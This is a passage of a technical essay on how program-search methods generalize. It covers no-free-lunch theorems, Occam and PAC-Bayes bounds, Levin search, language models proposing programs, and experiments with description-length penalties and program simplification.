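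Liu and colleagues also told the model to prefer simple patterns and limited their length. Without these measures, the model tended to start with long, over-specific patterns, but counterexamples ruled them out as they accumulated. Dropping the measures lost one success in 21 on the hardest group in that comparison and none on the two easier groups. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) applies a similar loop to invariants, with feedback on faulty steps in the model's proof.

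### No free lunch for optimization

Without a checker, people have to infer from an optimizer's record on some problems how it will do on others. The best-known limit on that inference comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a finite set X of possible answers and a finite set Y of scores, so that a problem is a function f from X to Y. An algorithm tries answers one at a time, sees their scores and never repeats an answer. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b,

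Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of scores that algorithm a sees in its first m tries on f, and c turns this sequence into a measure of performance. δ is 1 if the performance equals k and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which its algorithm achieves performance k. The two counts are equal for every k.

The eight functions from earlier show why. Suppose an algorithm has tried the first input and seen a 0. Of the four functions that remain, two give 1 on the second input and two give 1 on the third, so neither input is a better choice to try next. For the same reason, averaged over all functions, moving towards better scores works no better than moving towards worse scores or searching at random. Wolpert and Macready warned against generalizing from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems.

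Igel and Toussaint proved that the theorem holds exactly when functions with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely. This condition is weaker than the assumption critics usually object to, that all functions are equally likely. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 must have the same probability, and so must 011, 101 and 110, but the probability can differ between the two groups.

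Real problems rarely meet even this condition. A limit on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring answers is enough to violate it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems exist for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

This makes it possible for one algorithm to be better than another, but doesn't show which one is better. Wolpert and Macready pointed out that knowing the problems have some structure is no reason to choose a particular algorithm unless it fits that structure. Work on automated algorithm design now takes the same view. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) argues for matching algorithms to narrower classes of problems. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) considers searches in which a language model proposes the candidates, and treats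 what the model learned in pretraining as an assumption about which solutions are likely. It expects an advantage only on certain problems, including those whose good solutions resemble the training text.

### If simple problems are more likely

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible "misguided". Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced it with the assumption that an unknown computer program generated the problem, and that all programs are equally likely in the sense that coin flips determine their bits. The probability of a function f is then proportional to

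2^(−K(f | X, Y))

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f when it receives X and Y. This is description length again, now applied to the problem instead of the optimizer. Each extra bit halves the probability.

Under this distribution there is a free lunch once X is large enough: some algorithms need fewer tries than others, on average, to find the best answer. But Everitt and colleagues also proved that the average number of tries grows in proportion to the size of X for every algorithm, so no algorithm can beat random search by more than a constant factor.

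The obstacle is a class of functions that are simple but hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 1 for a single answer and 0 for all the others. A wrong try gives no clue to the needle's position, so finding it among |X| possible answers takes (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average if every position is equally likely. Yet a program for such a function has to specify little more than the position. With 1,024 possible answers, the position takes 10 bits, so each needle function has a probability of at least some constant times 1/1,024, and the 1,024 needle functions together have a probability of at least that constant. In a larger space, each needle function is less likely but there are more of them, so their combined probability does not shrink towards zero.

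The constants may be so small that this has little practical effect. For an optimizer with a 100-bit description, one of the bounds has a constant of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even with 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers it guarantees only that the search needs about one try. Everitt and colleagues accept that optimizers may differ substantially in speed, so the free lunch could still be large in practice.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, responded to similar work on learning from examples. He argued that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems occur, so an advantage under that assumption is consistent with the theorems. He also applied the theorems to choosing between optimizers by their past results. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Without an assumption about which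 problems come next, Jones's algorithms do better from now on in as many possible worlds as Smith's do.

The same argument applies to validation problems. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the candidate with the worst validation score works as well as choosing the one with the best. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose the worst. He notes that nobody disputes the assumption behind testing on unseen data, although that assumption is hard to write down. The proven bounds on the generalization gap use a simpler assumption, that the training problems and the new ones come from the same source.

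## What can be proved about program length and the number of problems

The basic result is the Occam bound, which limits how far a program's training score can exceed its average score on new problems. The limit depends only on the program's length, the number of training problems and the level of confidence. It holds even for a program that a search selected for its high training score. The training problems must be drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, but that source can produce any kind of problem. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) points out that the preference for some programs over others needn't be related to the source.

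### From one program to all programs

Take a single program, chosen before anyone has seen the training problems. It gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of n problems. The average of these scores is a sample average, like the result of an opinion poll, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading it can be. The probability that it exceeds the program's true average by more than ε is at most

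e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 problems, the probability of an excess of more than 0.05 is therefore at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

A search compares many programs and keeps one that scores well, so the limit has to hold for all programs at once. The probability that at least one program exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual programs (the union bound). Let δ be the total probability of failure we accept. We give each program of L bits a share of δ · 2^(−L), so longer programs, which are more numerous, get smaller shares.

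By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ if no program's code is the beginning of another's. An ordinary code needs extra bits to meet this condition. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) adds 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to a code of L bits, which is about 16 extra bits for a 200-bit program.

Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program satisfies

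training score − true score ≤ √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves a more general version in which the shares can follow any rule, not just program length, as long as they add up to at most δ and are fixed before anyone sees the training data.

For δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

| Program length (bits) | Training problems | Largest gap |
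|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.08 |

A 2,000-bit program is tiny, at only 250 bytes. If it scores 0.9 on 1,000 training problems, the bound guarantees a true score of at least 0.07. With 100,000 problems, the guarantee rises to 0.82. Halving the gap between the training score and the guaranteed score takes about four times as many problems.

If a program stores a table of answers and each entry takes b bits, then L = nb, and the limit never falls below √(b ln 2 / 2), however large n becomes. This minimum is 0.59 for one bit per problem. From three bits upwards it is more than 1, so the limit rules nothing out, because scores lie between 0 and 1.

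The bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not guarantee that a short program with a high score exists. Suppose coin flips determine the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no problems. A given program answers them all correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. There are at most 2²⁰⁰ programs of up to 200 bits in a code that satisfies Kraft's condition, so the probability that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. If a search finds such a program, the answers almost certainly follow some pattern.

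### Programs with a perfect training score

The limit falls faster for a program that solves every training problem. A program that fails on a fraction ε of new problems has a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ of solving n independent ones, which is at most e^(−εn). With the same shares as before, its error rate is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For 200 bits and 1,000 problems, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.27. For 2,000 bits and 100,000 problems, it gives 0.014 instead of 0.08. For 2,000 bits and 1,000 problems, it gives 1.39, which is no guarantee.

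Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also a fast way to learn. In a textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani require only that the rule's length grows more slowly than the number of examples, n, at most in proportion to nᵝ with β below 1. But the number of examples needed rises steeply as β approaches 1. For small target errors, halving the error takes about four times as many examples when β is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many when β is 0.9. A table of answers has β = 1, and Kearns and Vazirani would not expect it to have any predictive power.

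*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened a partial converse, which covers classes of rules where a rule plus a list of exceptions still belongs to the class. If any efficient method can learn such a class, then a method that finds short rules can learn it too.

Like jacobt's length penalty, the linear bound subtracts an amount proportional to L/n, but it subtracts 0.69 points per bit, while jacobt's rule subtracts 0.1. The rule can therefore favour a general program when there are still far too few problems for the bound to guarantee anything about it. In the earlier comparison, a 3,000-bit method overtook the table at 450 problems, but the linear bound starts to guarantee a positive score at about 2,100. For programs that make some mistakes, the square-root form applies, and no fixed penalty per bit reproduces it exactly.

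### Minimum description length

Another way to weigh length against mistakes is to measure both in bits. The minimum description length principle, as *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) explains, chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data D once the hypothesis is known. For a set of problems, this two-part code can be a program followed by corrections for the answers it gets wrong.

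Suppose there are 1,000 problems with 6-bit answers. A 3,000-bit program solves them all, and a 1,000-bit program solves 90%. Each of the shorter program's 100 mistakes needs a 16-bit correction, with 10 bits to identify the problem and 6 for the answer. Its total is therefore 2,600 bits, which is less than 3,000. With 10,000 problems, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and each correction takes 20 bits because there are more problems to distinguish. Its total is then 21,000 bits, while the perfect program still takes 3,000. The principle therefore favours a more complex program only when there are enough problems to justify the extra length. jacobt's rule is also a code of this kind, with a fixed penalty of 10 bits for each point lost.

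Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study a simpler version that picks the shortest rule with no mistakes. The true rule also makes no mistakes, so the chosen rule is never longer. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the length of the true rule, not on how many other rules the language can express. Making a class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description of each rule, which adds 0.014 to the linear bound at 1,000 problems.

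Padhi and colleagues found that richer grammars let in more wrong programs, but they required a program to be right on every input. The Occam bound concerns the average over a source of problems, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues against restricting the language at all and recommends combining a flexible set of possible solutions with a preference for simple ones.

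### Levin's search

Finding the shortest program that fits is much harder than stating a bound for it. No procedure can find it in general, partly because a short program may run for an extremely long time or never stop. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that takes running time into account and suits problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, describe it as a series of phases. In phase k, the search runs every program of L ≤ k bits for up to 2^(k−L) steps. If none solves the problem, it starts phase k + 1. A program that needs t steps therefore succeeds in the first phase for which

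k ≥ L + log₂ t

For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 30. Adding one bit to the program's length delays success by one phase, as does doubling its running time.

The logarithm makes a large difference when one program has to solve many problems. Suppose each answer takes 20 bits, and a general program finds it by testing all 2²⁰ possibilities at one step each. For one problem, storing the answer adds 20 bits and searching for it adds log₂ 2²⁰ = 20, so the two amounts are equal. For 1,000 problems, storing the answers adds 20,000 bits. Searching takes 1,000 times as long, but this raises its penalty only from 20 to about 30. jacobt's time penalty instead grows in proportion to the number of steps.

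The disadvantage of Levin's search is that it can take up to about 2ᴸ times as long as running the successful program alone, where L is the program's length in bits. For a 50-bit program, that is a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Schaul and Schmidhuber reduce the factor by giving short codes to programs that already suit the domain. For a mixture of solvable and unsolvable logic puzzles, their language contained little more than two existing solvers, one of which could be run with different random seeds. By design, the search was at most three times slower than the better solver. But such a language cannot express a new kind of solver, and Schaul and Schmidhuber regard this trade-off between speed and generality as unavoidable.

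### Choosing an algorithm from a family

Many outer searches only tune an existing algorithm. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, analyse this as a learning problem. There is a family of algorithms and an unknown source of problems, and each algorithm has a cost between 0 and H on each problem. The learner sees m problems and picks the algorithm with the lowest average cost. The averages are within ε of their true values for the whole family, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

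m ≥ c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and d is the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how many problems the family can fit in any pattern. It is the size of the largest group of problems for which, with one fixed threshold cost per problem, the family can produce every pattern of results above and below the thresholds. Three problems have eight such patterns.

A finite family of M algorithms has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂ M. The family of all L-bit programs has 2ᴸ members, so its pseudo-dimension is at most L, and the bound on the gap again depends on the ratio of bits to problems. Small families need few problems. For example, if someone picks one of seven solvers by its average score on 1,000 problems, the Occam bound with equal shares limits the gap to 0.05.

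A family with a real-valued setting has infinitely many members, and writing the setting down may take infinitely many digits. Gupta and Roughgarden proved that many such families still have a small pseudo-dimension. These include broad classes of greedy rules, which build a solution by repeatedly taking the option that looks best.

One example is the 2016 auction in which the US government bought back broadcasting licences. A greedy rule ranked television stations by their value and by how much they interfered with others, and the designers chose the exact formula by trial and error on artificial problems. The theory offers some justification for this if the set of possible formulas is simple enough, but it does not show that the artificial problems were representative.

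Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, give a general reason why such families can be manageable. A tiny change in a setting can abruptly alter an algorithm's result, but on any one problem this often happens at only a limited number of points. Suppose an algorithm has one setting and its score on each problem changes only at 100 such points. Then 1,000 problems divide the possible settings into at most 100,001 intervals, and every setting within an interval gives the same training scores. Choosing an interval takes about 17 bits, which roughly replace the infinite string of digits needed to specify a setting exactly.

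The main theorem covers several settings at once and more complicated patterns of scores. It holds however people tune the settings, by hand or by automatic search. Balcan's survey *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) warns that a complex enough family can still memorise solutions to particular training problems.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for learned update rules

A learned update rule may have thousands of real-valued parameters. If each is stored in a fixed number of bits, the rule's description length is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A rule with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits is 320,000 bits long, and it would take about 11 million training problems for the Occam bound to limit the gap to 0.1.

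PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce this number by counting only the precision the parameters need. They apply to a distribution Q over parameter values instead of a single choice. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution P, the prior. The term L ln 2 then becomes KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from P. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform over an eighth of that range, this term is ln 8, or 3 bits. If only a thousandth of the range works well and Q is uniform over that part, the term is about 10 bits. Langford's version of the bound has one small extra term and reduces to a form of the Occam bound when Q puts all its probability on a single program.

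In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, Sucker and Ochs (2022) applied this theory to learned optimizers. To their knowledge, theirs was the first framework for learning optimization algorithms with proven generalization guarantees. They had to extend the usual bounds because an optimizer that diverges can have an arbitrarily large loss. Their method lets the user accept a lower probability of convergence in exchange for greater speed. They demonstrated it by learning the settings of standard algorithms, not a new update rule.

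The follow-up *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) reports four experiments, on problems ranging from smooth ones with a single minimum to irregular ones with many. The learned algorithm clearly outperformed a standard one in all four. Standard algorithms often come with guarantees for every function in a class, including the worst. A learned algorithm can be faster because its guarantee covers only problems from the same source as its training problems, and holds only with high probability.

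Another way to tighten the bounds is to reduce the compressed size of trained networks, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) does. Wilson describes a simple method in which one trains a model, measures its training loss, and uses the size of the stored file as its description length. According to Wilson, such methods have produced informative bounds for models with millions or even billions of parameters. Informative bounds are harder to get for learned optimizers, because a whole problem counts as only one data point.

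### A language model as the proposer

Trying every short program takes too long, even though the Occam bound makes learning one look easy. With 128 possible characters, there are about 10²¹ programs of ten characters. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose the candidates instead. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means choosing the candidate with the lowest error on a sample. They call the method LLM-PV, and called it LLM-ERM in an earlier version of the paper.

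The model receives 100 labelled examples of a yes-or-no rule and writes up to five Python programs. The method runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The second set is important for the proof because the Occam bound requires preferences among programs to be fixed in advance, and the model's preferences depend on the first 100 examples.

With GPT-5-Thinking and tools for running code, the method reached 100% accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, measured on 10,000 new examples. One task was to tell whether ten unknown positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. A short program can do this, but a small neural network trained on 100,000 examples didn't learn that solution. It fitted all the training examples but scored only 50.7% on new ones, about the same as guessing.

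Singhal and colleagues' guarantee depends on how often the model proposes a good program. For it to hold with 95% confidence after five proposals, each proposal must have a better than even chance of being good. Even then, the guarantee allows the selected program an error rate up to 35 percentage points above the level that counts as good. On the ten-position task, the Occam bound guarantees a compact program 99.5% accuracy with 100,000 examples but gives no guarantee with 200. The results on fresh examples are therefore much stronger evidence than either theorem.

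The method can find only rules that the model generates. It scored 50.1% on a rule based on SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, although a few lines of Python can compute such a rule. It scored 100% on prime numbers. In one recorded run on that task, the model tried simple rules about digits and then produced the Miller–Rabin test, a well-known algorithm that was probably in its training text. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when the model had to find a rule for whether the number plus 47 was prime. Singhal and colleagues take this score as a sign that the model was not merely repeating familiar patterns, but the drop suggests that familiarity helped.

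### When the new problems come from elsewhere

None of these guarantees covers problems from a different source. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes the original results as limited to noiseless, independent examples from a single distribution. A hand-picked benchmark is not a random sample of the problems people will meet later. If it contains many variants of the same problem, its effective size is also smaller than its number of entries.

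A preference for short programs can even be harmful on problems from outside the training source. Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set contains every string of up to four symbols, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A program that lists these two strings makes no mistakes on the training set and can be shorter than one that counts the symbols, but it fails on every longer string of the right form.

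They found a similar effect in small neural networks trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One network read the whole calculation, while the other saw only the part it was working on. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on new calculations within the training length, but on calculations 1.5 to 2 times the maximum training length, the first scored 14.2% and the second 99.6%. Yang and colleagues proved that the first kind of network can also represent the rule that uses only the current part, with a modest increase in size. The Occam bounds for the two approaches therefore differ by little more than a constant factor. Hiding irrelevant information ruled out shortcuts that a preference for simplicity allowed, which counts against Wilson's recommendation to rely only on that preference.

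### The choice of language and the looseness of the bounds

Description length also depends on the language. If a programming language had a built-in command for the ten-position task, a program would only need to name the positions. That takes 44 bits, and the linear bound would limit the error to 0.17 with 200 examples. But the language has to be chosen before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise, someone could add a command that prints all the stored answers, and the table would become very short. Similarly, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that building knowledge of the problem into a prior tightens a bound if the knowledge is correct and may loosen it if it is not.

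The essay *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that the proof works because short programs are few, not because they are simple. Suppose we number all programs and consider only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to 1,000. There are 168 of them, and most are enormously long. Yet if one of them fits 1,000 training examples perfectly, its error rate is below 0.9% with 95% confidence. This bound comes from giving each program an equal share of δ, the 5% failure probability, which amounts to giving each a code of between 7 and 8 bits.

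A long program may also generalize well without such a guarantee. Adding comments to a program lengthens it without changing its answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) avoids this problem by basing L on the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers, but that length can't be computed in general. Choi and colleagues' update rule worked on many kinds of model after training on only four networks. If each network counts as one problem, the Occam bound allows a gap of 0.61 even for a program of zero length.

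Langford acknowledges that bounds based on training scores are often too loose to use, but in Langford's tests on standard data sets, a version of the Occam bound always gave some information. On some of the smaller sets, it was better than setting aside a fifth of the data for testing. Langford also proved that nobody can improve the bound much without more information, because for some problems the gap comes close to the limit.

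Held-out problems provide this information. If someone tests a program once on 1,000 held-out problems, the limit is 0.04 whatever the program's length, because the search did not use those problems to choose the program.

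## Experiments on length penalties and simplification

The bounds limit how far a short program's training score can differ from its score on new problems, but they don't show whether a search that penalises length finds better programs. To be useful, the penalty has to raise the score on held-out data, which the search has not used. A smaller generalization gap is not enough, because a program that returns nothing scores zero on both training and new problems and so has no gap. In experiments so far, length penalties have raised held-out scores for some kinds of program and data but not for others.

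### Learning logic programs

Inductive logic programming searches for rules that explain a set of facts. From a family tree, for example, it might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The user supplies positive examples, which the rules should imply, and negative examples, which they should not. A search can memorise by adding a separate rule for each positive example. According to *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), overfitting in this field often takes the form of extra rules that cover mislabelled examples.

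A common remedy is to minimise a simple description-length cost:

cost = wrong predictions + number of literals

Literals are the single statements that make up a rule. The grandparent rule has three, one for the conclusion and two for the conditions, so it lowers the cost only if it corrects at least four predictions. A rule with one condition that covers a single mislabelled example adds two literals and removes one mistake, so it raises the cost. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, found that a system built on this idea could predict more accurately than existing ones on several kinds of noisy data. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)

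Most older comparisons of such costs used search methods that could miss the best program, which made it hard to tell a bad cost from a bad search. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, avoided this by using Popper, a system that always finds a program with the lowest possible cost. They ran it without a time limit on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, ranging from chess endgames to predicting which chemicals cause cancer in rodents. Of the seven costs they compared, these three did best:

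| What the search minimised | Mean accuracy on test data | Domains where it ranked first, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 88% | 7 |
| Mistakes, with length as a tie-breaker | 87% | 15 |
| Mistakes plus length (MDL) | 83% | 10 |

The MDL cost was the most uneven of the three. It gave the highest accuracy when there were more than 100 positive examples, but did significantly worse than the other costs when there were fewer than ten. On a task about battery faults in a satellite, it produced no rules at all. On a database about a university department, the tie-breaker cost led to a program of five literals that covered five positive examples and wrongly covered two negative ones. Under the MDL cost, that program adds 7 for its five literals and two false positives but removes only 5 for the positive examples it covers, so the search returned nothing.

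All the searches for a given task used the same restricted language, which probably gave the mistakes-only search fewer ways to memorise than a general programming language would have. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a length penalty when the language is already restricted.

### How much an example is worth

*Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) objects that the MDL cost compares a number of examples with a number of literals, so the effect of the penalty depends on the size of the data set. Some dependence is intended, because more data can justify a longer program, but it is harder to defend treating one literal as equal to one mistake for every kind of data.

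Hocquette and Cropper's tests included 328 string-editing tasks like those that Flash Fill handles, each with five positive examples and no negative ones. Returning no program has a cost of 5, so even a perfect program lowers the cost only if it has four literals or fewer. But each example contains a whole output string. With 95 printable characters, a ten-character string takes about 66 bits, and five of them take about 330. If a literal takes 10 bits, a program of 30 literals takes 300 bits, which is still less than the strings it replaces. An encoding that counted characters would therefore allow much longer programs from the same examples.

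Hocquette and Cropper acknowledge that their encoding is one of several possible encodings. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies a related principle to programs that carry probabilities.

### Neural networks and formal languages

The length of a neural network is less obvious because its parameters are real numbers, so the usual penalties act on the size of the weights instead. The L1 penalty adds λΣ|wᵢ| to the training loss, which encourages weights of zero. The L2 penalty adds λΣwᵢ², which discourages large weights. In both, λ sets the penalty's strength.

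Neither penalty measures how much information the weights contain. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a small weight with many digits could in principle store the whole training set. Their code for a network lists its units, each unit's type, bias and activation function, and the connections between units. It writes each weight as a signed fraction, so 0.02234 takes more bits than 0.1, although it is smaller, because it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. Their objective adds the length of this code to the training loss, which is the length of the training data when encoded with the network's predictions.

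Abudy and colleagues tested the objective on six formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. The network reads a string and predicts the probability of each possible next symbol. For each language, they already had a network that gave the correct probabilities. They put one copy into a population of random networks and ran an evolutionary search that could change both the weights and the structure. The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest achievable loss.

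| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| The same, then as many c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The one negative figure is possible because the test set contains only strings up to a certain length. Even the runs with no penalty had a size limit of three times the correct network's length.

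With L1, L2 or no penalty, the selected networks fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, but did worse on the test strings. They overfitted even though the search started with a correct solution in its population. When the search could change only the weights, MDL's gap was at most 0.8%. L1 also did better, with a gap of at most 2.8% on five of the languages, but its gap on the English fragment was still 12.7%. Much of L1's disadvantage in the first experiment may therefore have arisen because it does not count added structure.

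Minimizing the MDL objective also reduced accuracy in exchange for a shorter network. For matched parentheses and brackets, it replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one. The shorter network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so the total fell by 243 bits, but the loss on test strings rose by 2%. With enough training data, the correct network would have the lower total.

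These experiments test whether an objective keeps a correct solution, which is easier than finding one. Abudy and colleagues note that earlier work with the same kind of objective failed to learn the language of parentheses and brackets because of limitations in the search. The configuration lists one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

Finding a solution is difficult because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. The length of a weight written as a fraction does not change smoothly, since 0.1 is short but a weight very close to it can be extremely long. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), which studies the same objective, describes the resulting loss surface as poorly suited to gradient methods. Each of Abudy and colleagues' evolutionary runs used 252 processor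 cores for up to 48 hours, while their gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

Those gradient-descent runs again started from correct networks, and compared only L1, L2 and no penalty on three of the languages. L1 and L2 gave higher test losses than no penalty on all three. Abudy and colleagues attribute this to the objectives, but overfitting can't explain most of these results, because the training loss was also above the optimum in five of the six runs with a penalty. The penalties were probably too strong. The paper lists a single strength, λ = 1, for these runs, and a weaker penalty might have raised the losses less.

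Prequential coding instead measures description length without encoding the network. The network predicts each example before training on it, and the description length is the sum of its losses on these predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends this approach for analysing how neural networks learn from additional training, because the relationship between their number of parameters and their effective complexity is unclear. Memorising earlier examples doesn't reduce the total unless it helps to predict later ones, so the measure resembles a series of small held-out tests.

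### Simplifying programs after the search

Another option is to leave the search unchanged and shorten the program it produces. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) did this with programs from PushGP, a system that evolves programs by mutation, recombination and selection. They took about 900 programs for 24 problems, mostly adapted from introductory programming courses. All had passed every training case, but only 65% passed every test case.

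Helmuth and colleagues' procedure removes one or a few random pieces of a program and runs it again on the training cases. It keeps the change if the program's errors are exactly the same as before, and otherwise restores the previous version. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as many program evaluations as ten generations of evolution with 1,000 programs. They tried five variants of the procedure and used each one to simplify every program 100 times.

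Most programs shrank to half their size or less, and the share that passed every test case rose from 65% to 76%. Simplified versions passed every test case 34% of the time when the original program had failed at least one, and failed only 1.3% of the time when the original had passed them all.

The improvement has to come from removing code that made no difference on the training cases but did on the test cases. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but contains a stray instruction that gives a wrong answer when the first number is above 1,000. If no training case has such a number, evolution does not select against the instruction, but simplification will probably remove it. If no training case contains a negative number, simplification may also remove code that handles negative numbers correctly. How often each happens depends on how well the training cases cover the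 possible inputs.

Double Letters was the only problem on which simplification lowered the share of programs that passed every test case. Five of its six evolved programs still passed after simplification, but the sixth often failed. Only 37 of the sixth program's 100 simplified versions still passed with the variant of simplification that works directly on the program text.

That variant produced the smallest programs on average. It ranked last of the five for generalization, but the differences between the variants were not statistically significant. Unlike the other four, it could remove unnecessary parentheses, which counted towards a program's size. Removing them often makes a program shorter without changing what it does.

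### Program growth and overfitting

Evolved programs often keep growing without getting better at their task. *Simplification of genetic programs*, a later survey, calls this bloating. If length directly caused overfitting, we would expect growth and overfitting to occur together.

The evidence is divided on whether shorter programs generalize better. Helmuth and colleagues found that programs simplified to a size below about 25 were much more likely to start passing the test cases than larger ones. But this comparison pooled all 24 problems, and the problems with the worst generalization also had some of the largest programs. Hard problems may lead to both longer programs and more failures.

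Helmuth and colleagues also cite two papers with contrary results, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) and Silva, Dignum and Vanneschi (2012), in which size and generalization were not always related. Those studies mostly concerned programs stored as trees, which are especially prone to the growth that *Simplification of genetic programs* describes. PushGP programs don't show the same general tendency to grow, so Helmuth and colleagues are unsure how relevant the older results are.

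Length is a poor measure of how complicated a program's behaviour is. PushGP programs contain instructions that do nothing because their inputs are missing, and others whose results are never used. Such code adds length but cannot cause overfitting while it stays inactive. Even a short formula can fluctuate wildly between the training points.

Hocquette and Cropper also cite a 2011 study by Zahálka and Železný that attributes overfitting to the number of hypotheses a search tests, not their complexity. This agrees with the reasoning behind the Occam bound, where short programs are less likely to overfit because there are fewer of them.

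### Solving puzzles by compression

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present CompressARC, a system based on description length. It solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle illustrates a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one cell to the right", with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle.

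The idea is to find a short program that prints the entire puzzle, including an answer. The program has to reproduce the known grids, but the answer it prints can be anything. If the shortest program works by expressing the hidden rule, its answer should follow the rule too.

Searching all short programs would take too long, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance. It draws random numbers z, passes them through the network to get colour probabilities for every cell, and then draws the colours. Gradient descent minimises an estimate of the bits needed to make these draws produce the known grids:

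L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term is the code length needed to specify z when it is drawn from a learned distribution, with mean μ and spread Σ, instead of from standard random noise. It uses the same measure of difference as the PAC-Bayes bounds. The second term is the code length needed to correct the network's colour predictions on the known grids. Together they form a two-part code in which z describes the puzzle and the corrections encode the rest.

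CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with 2,000 training steps per puzzle, or about 20 minutes, and two guesses at each answer. It solved 34.75% of the benchmark's training puzzles, which Liao and Gu had used to help design the network but not to train it. A standard image network, trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

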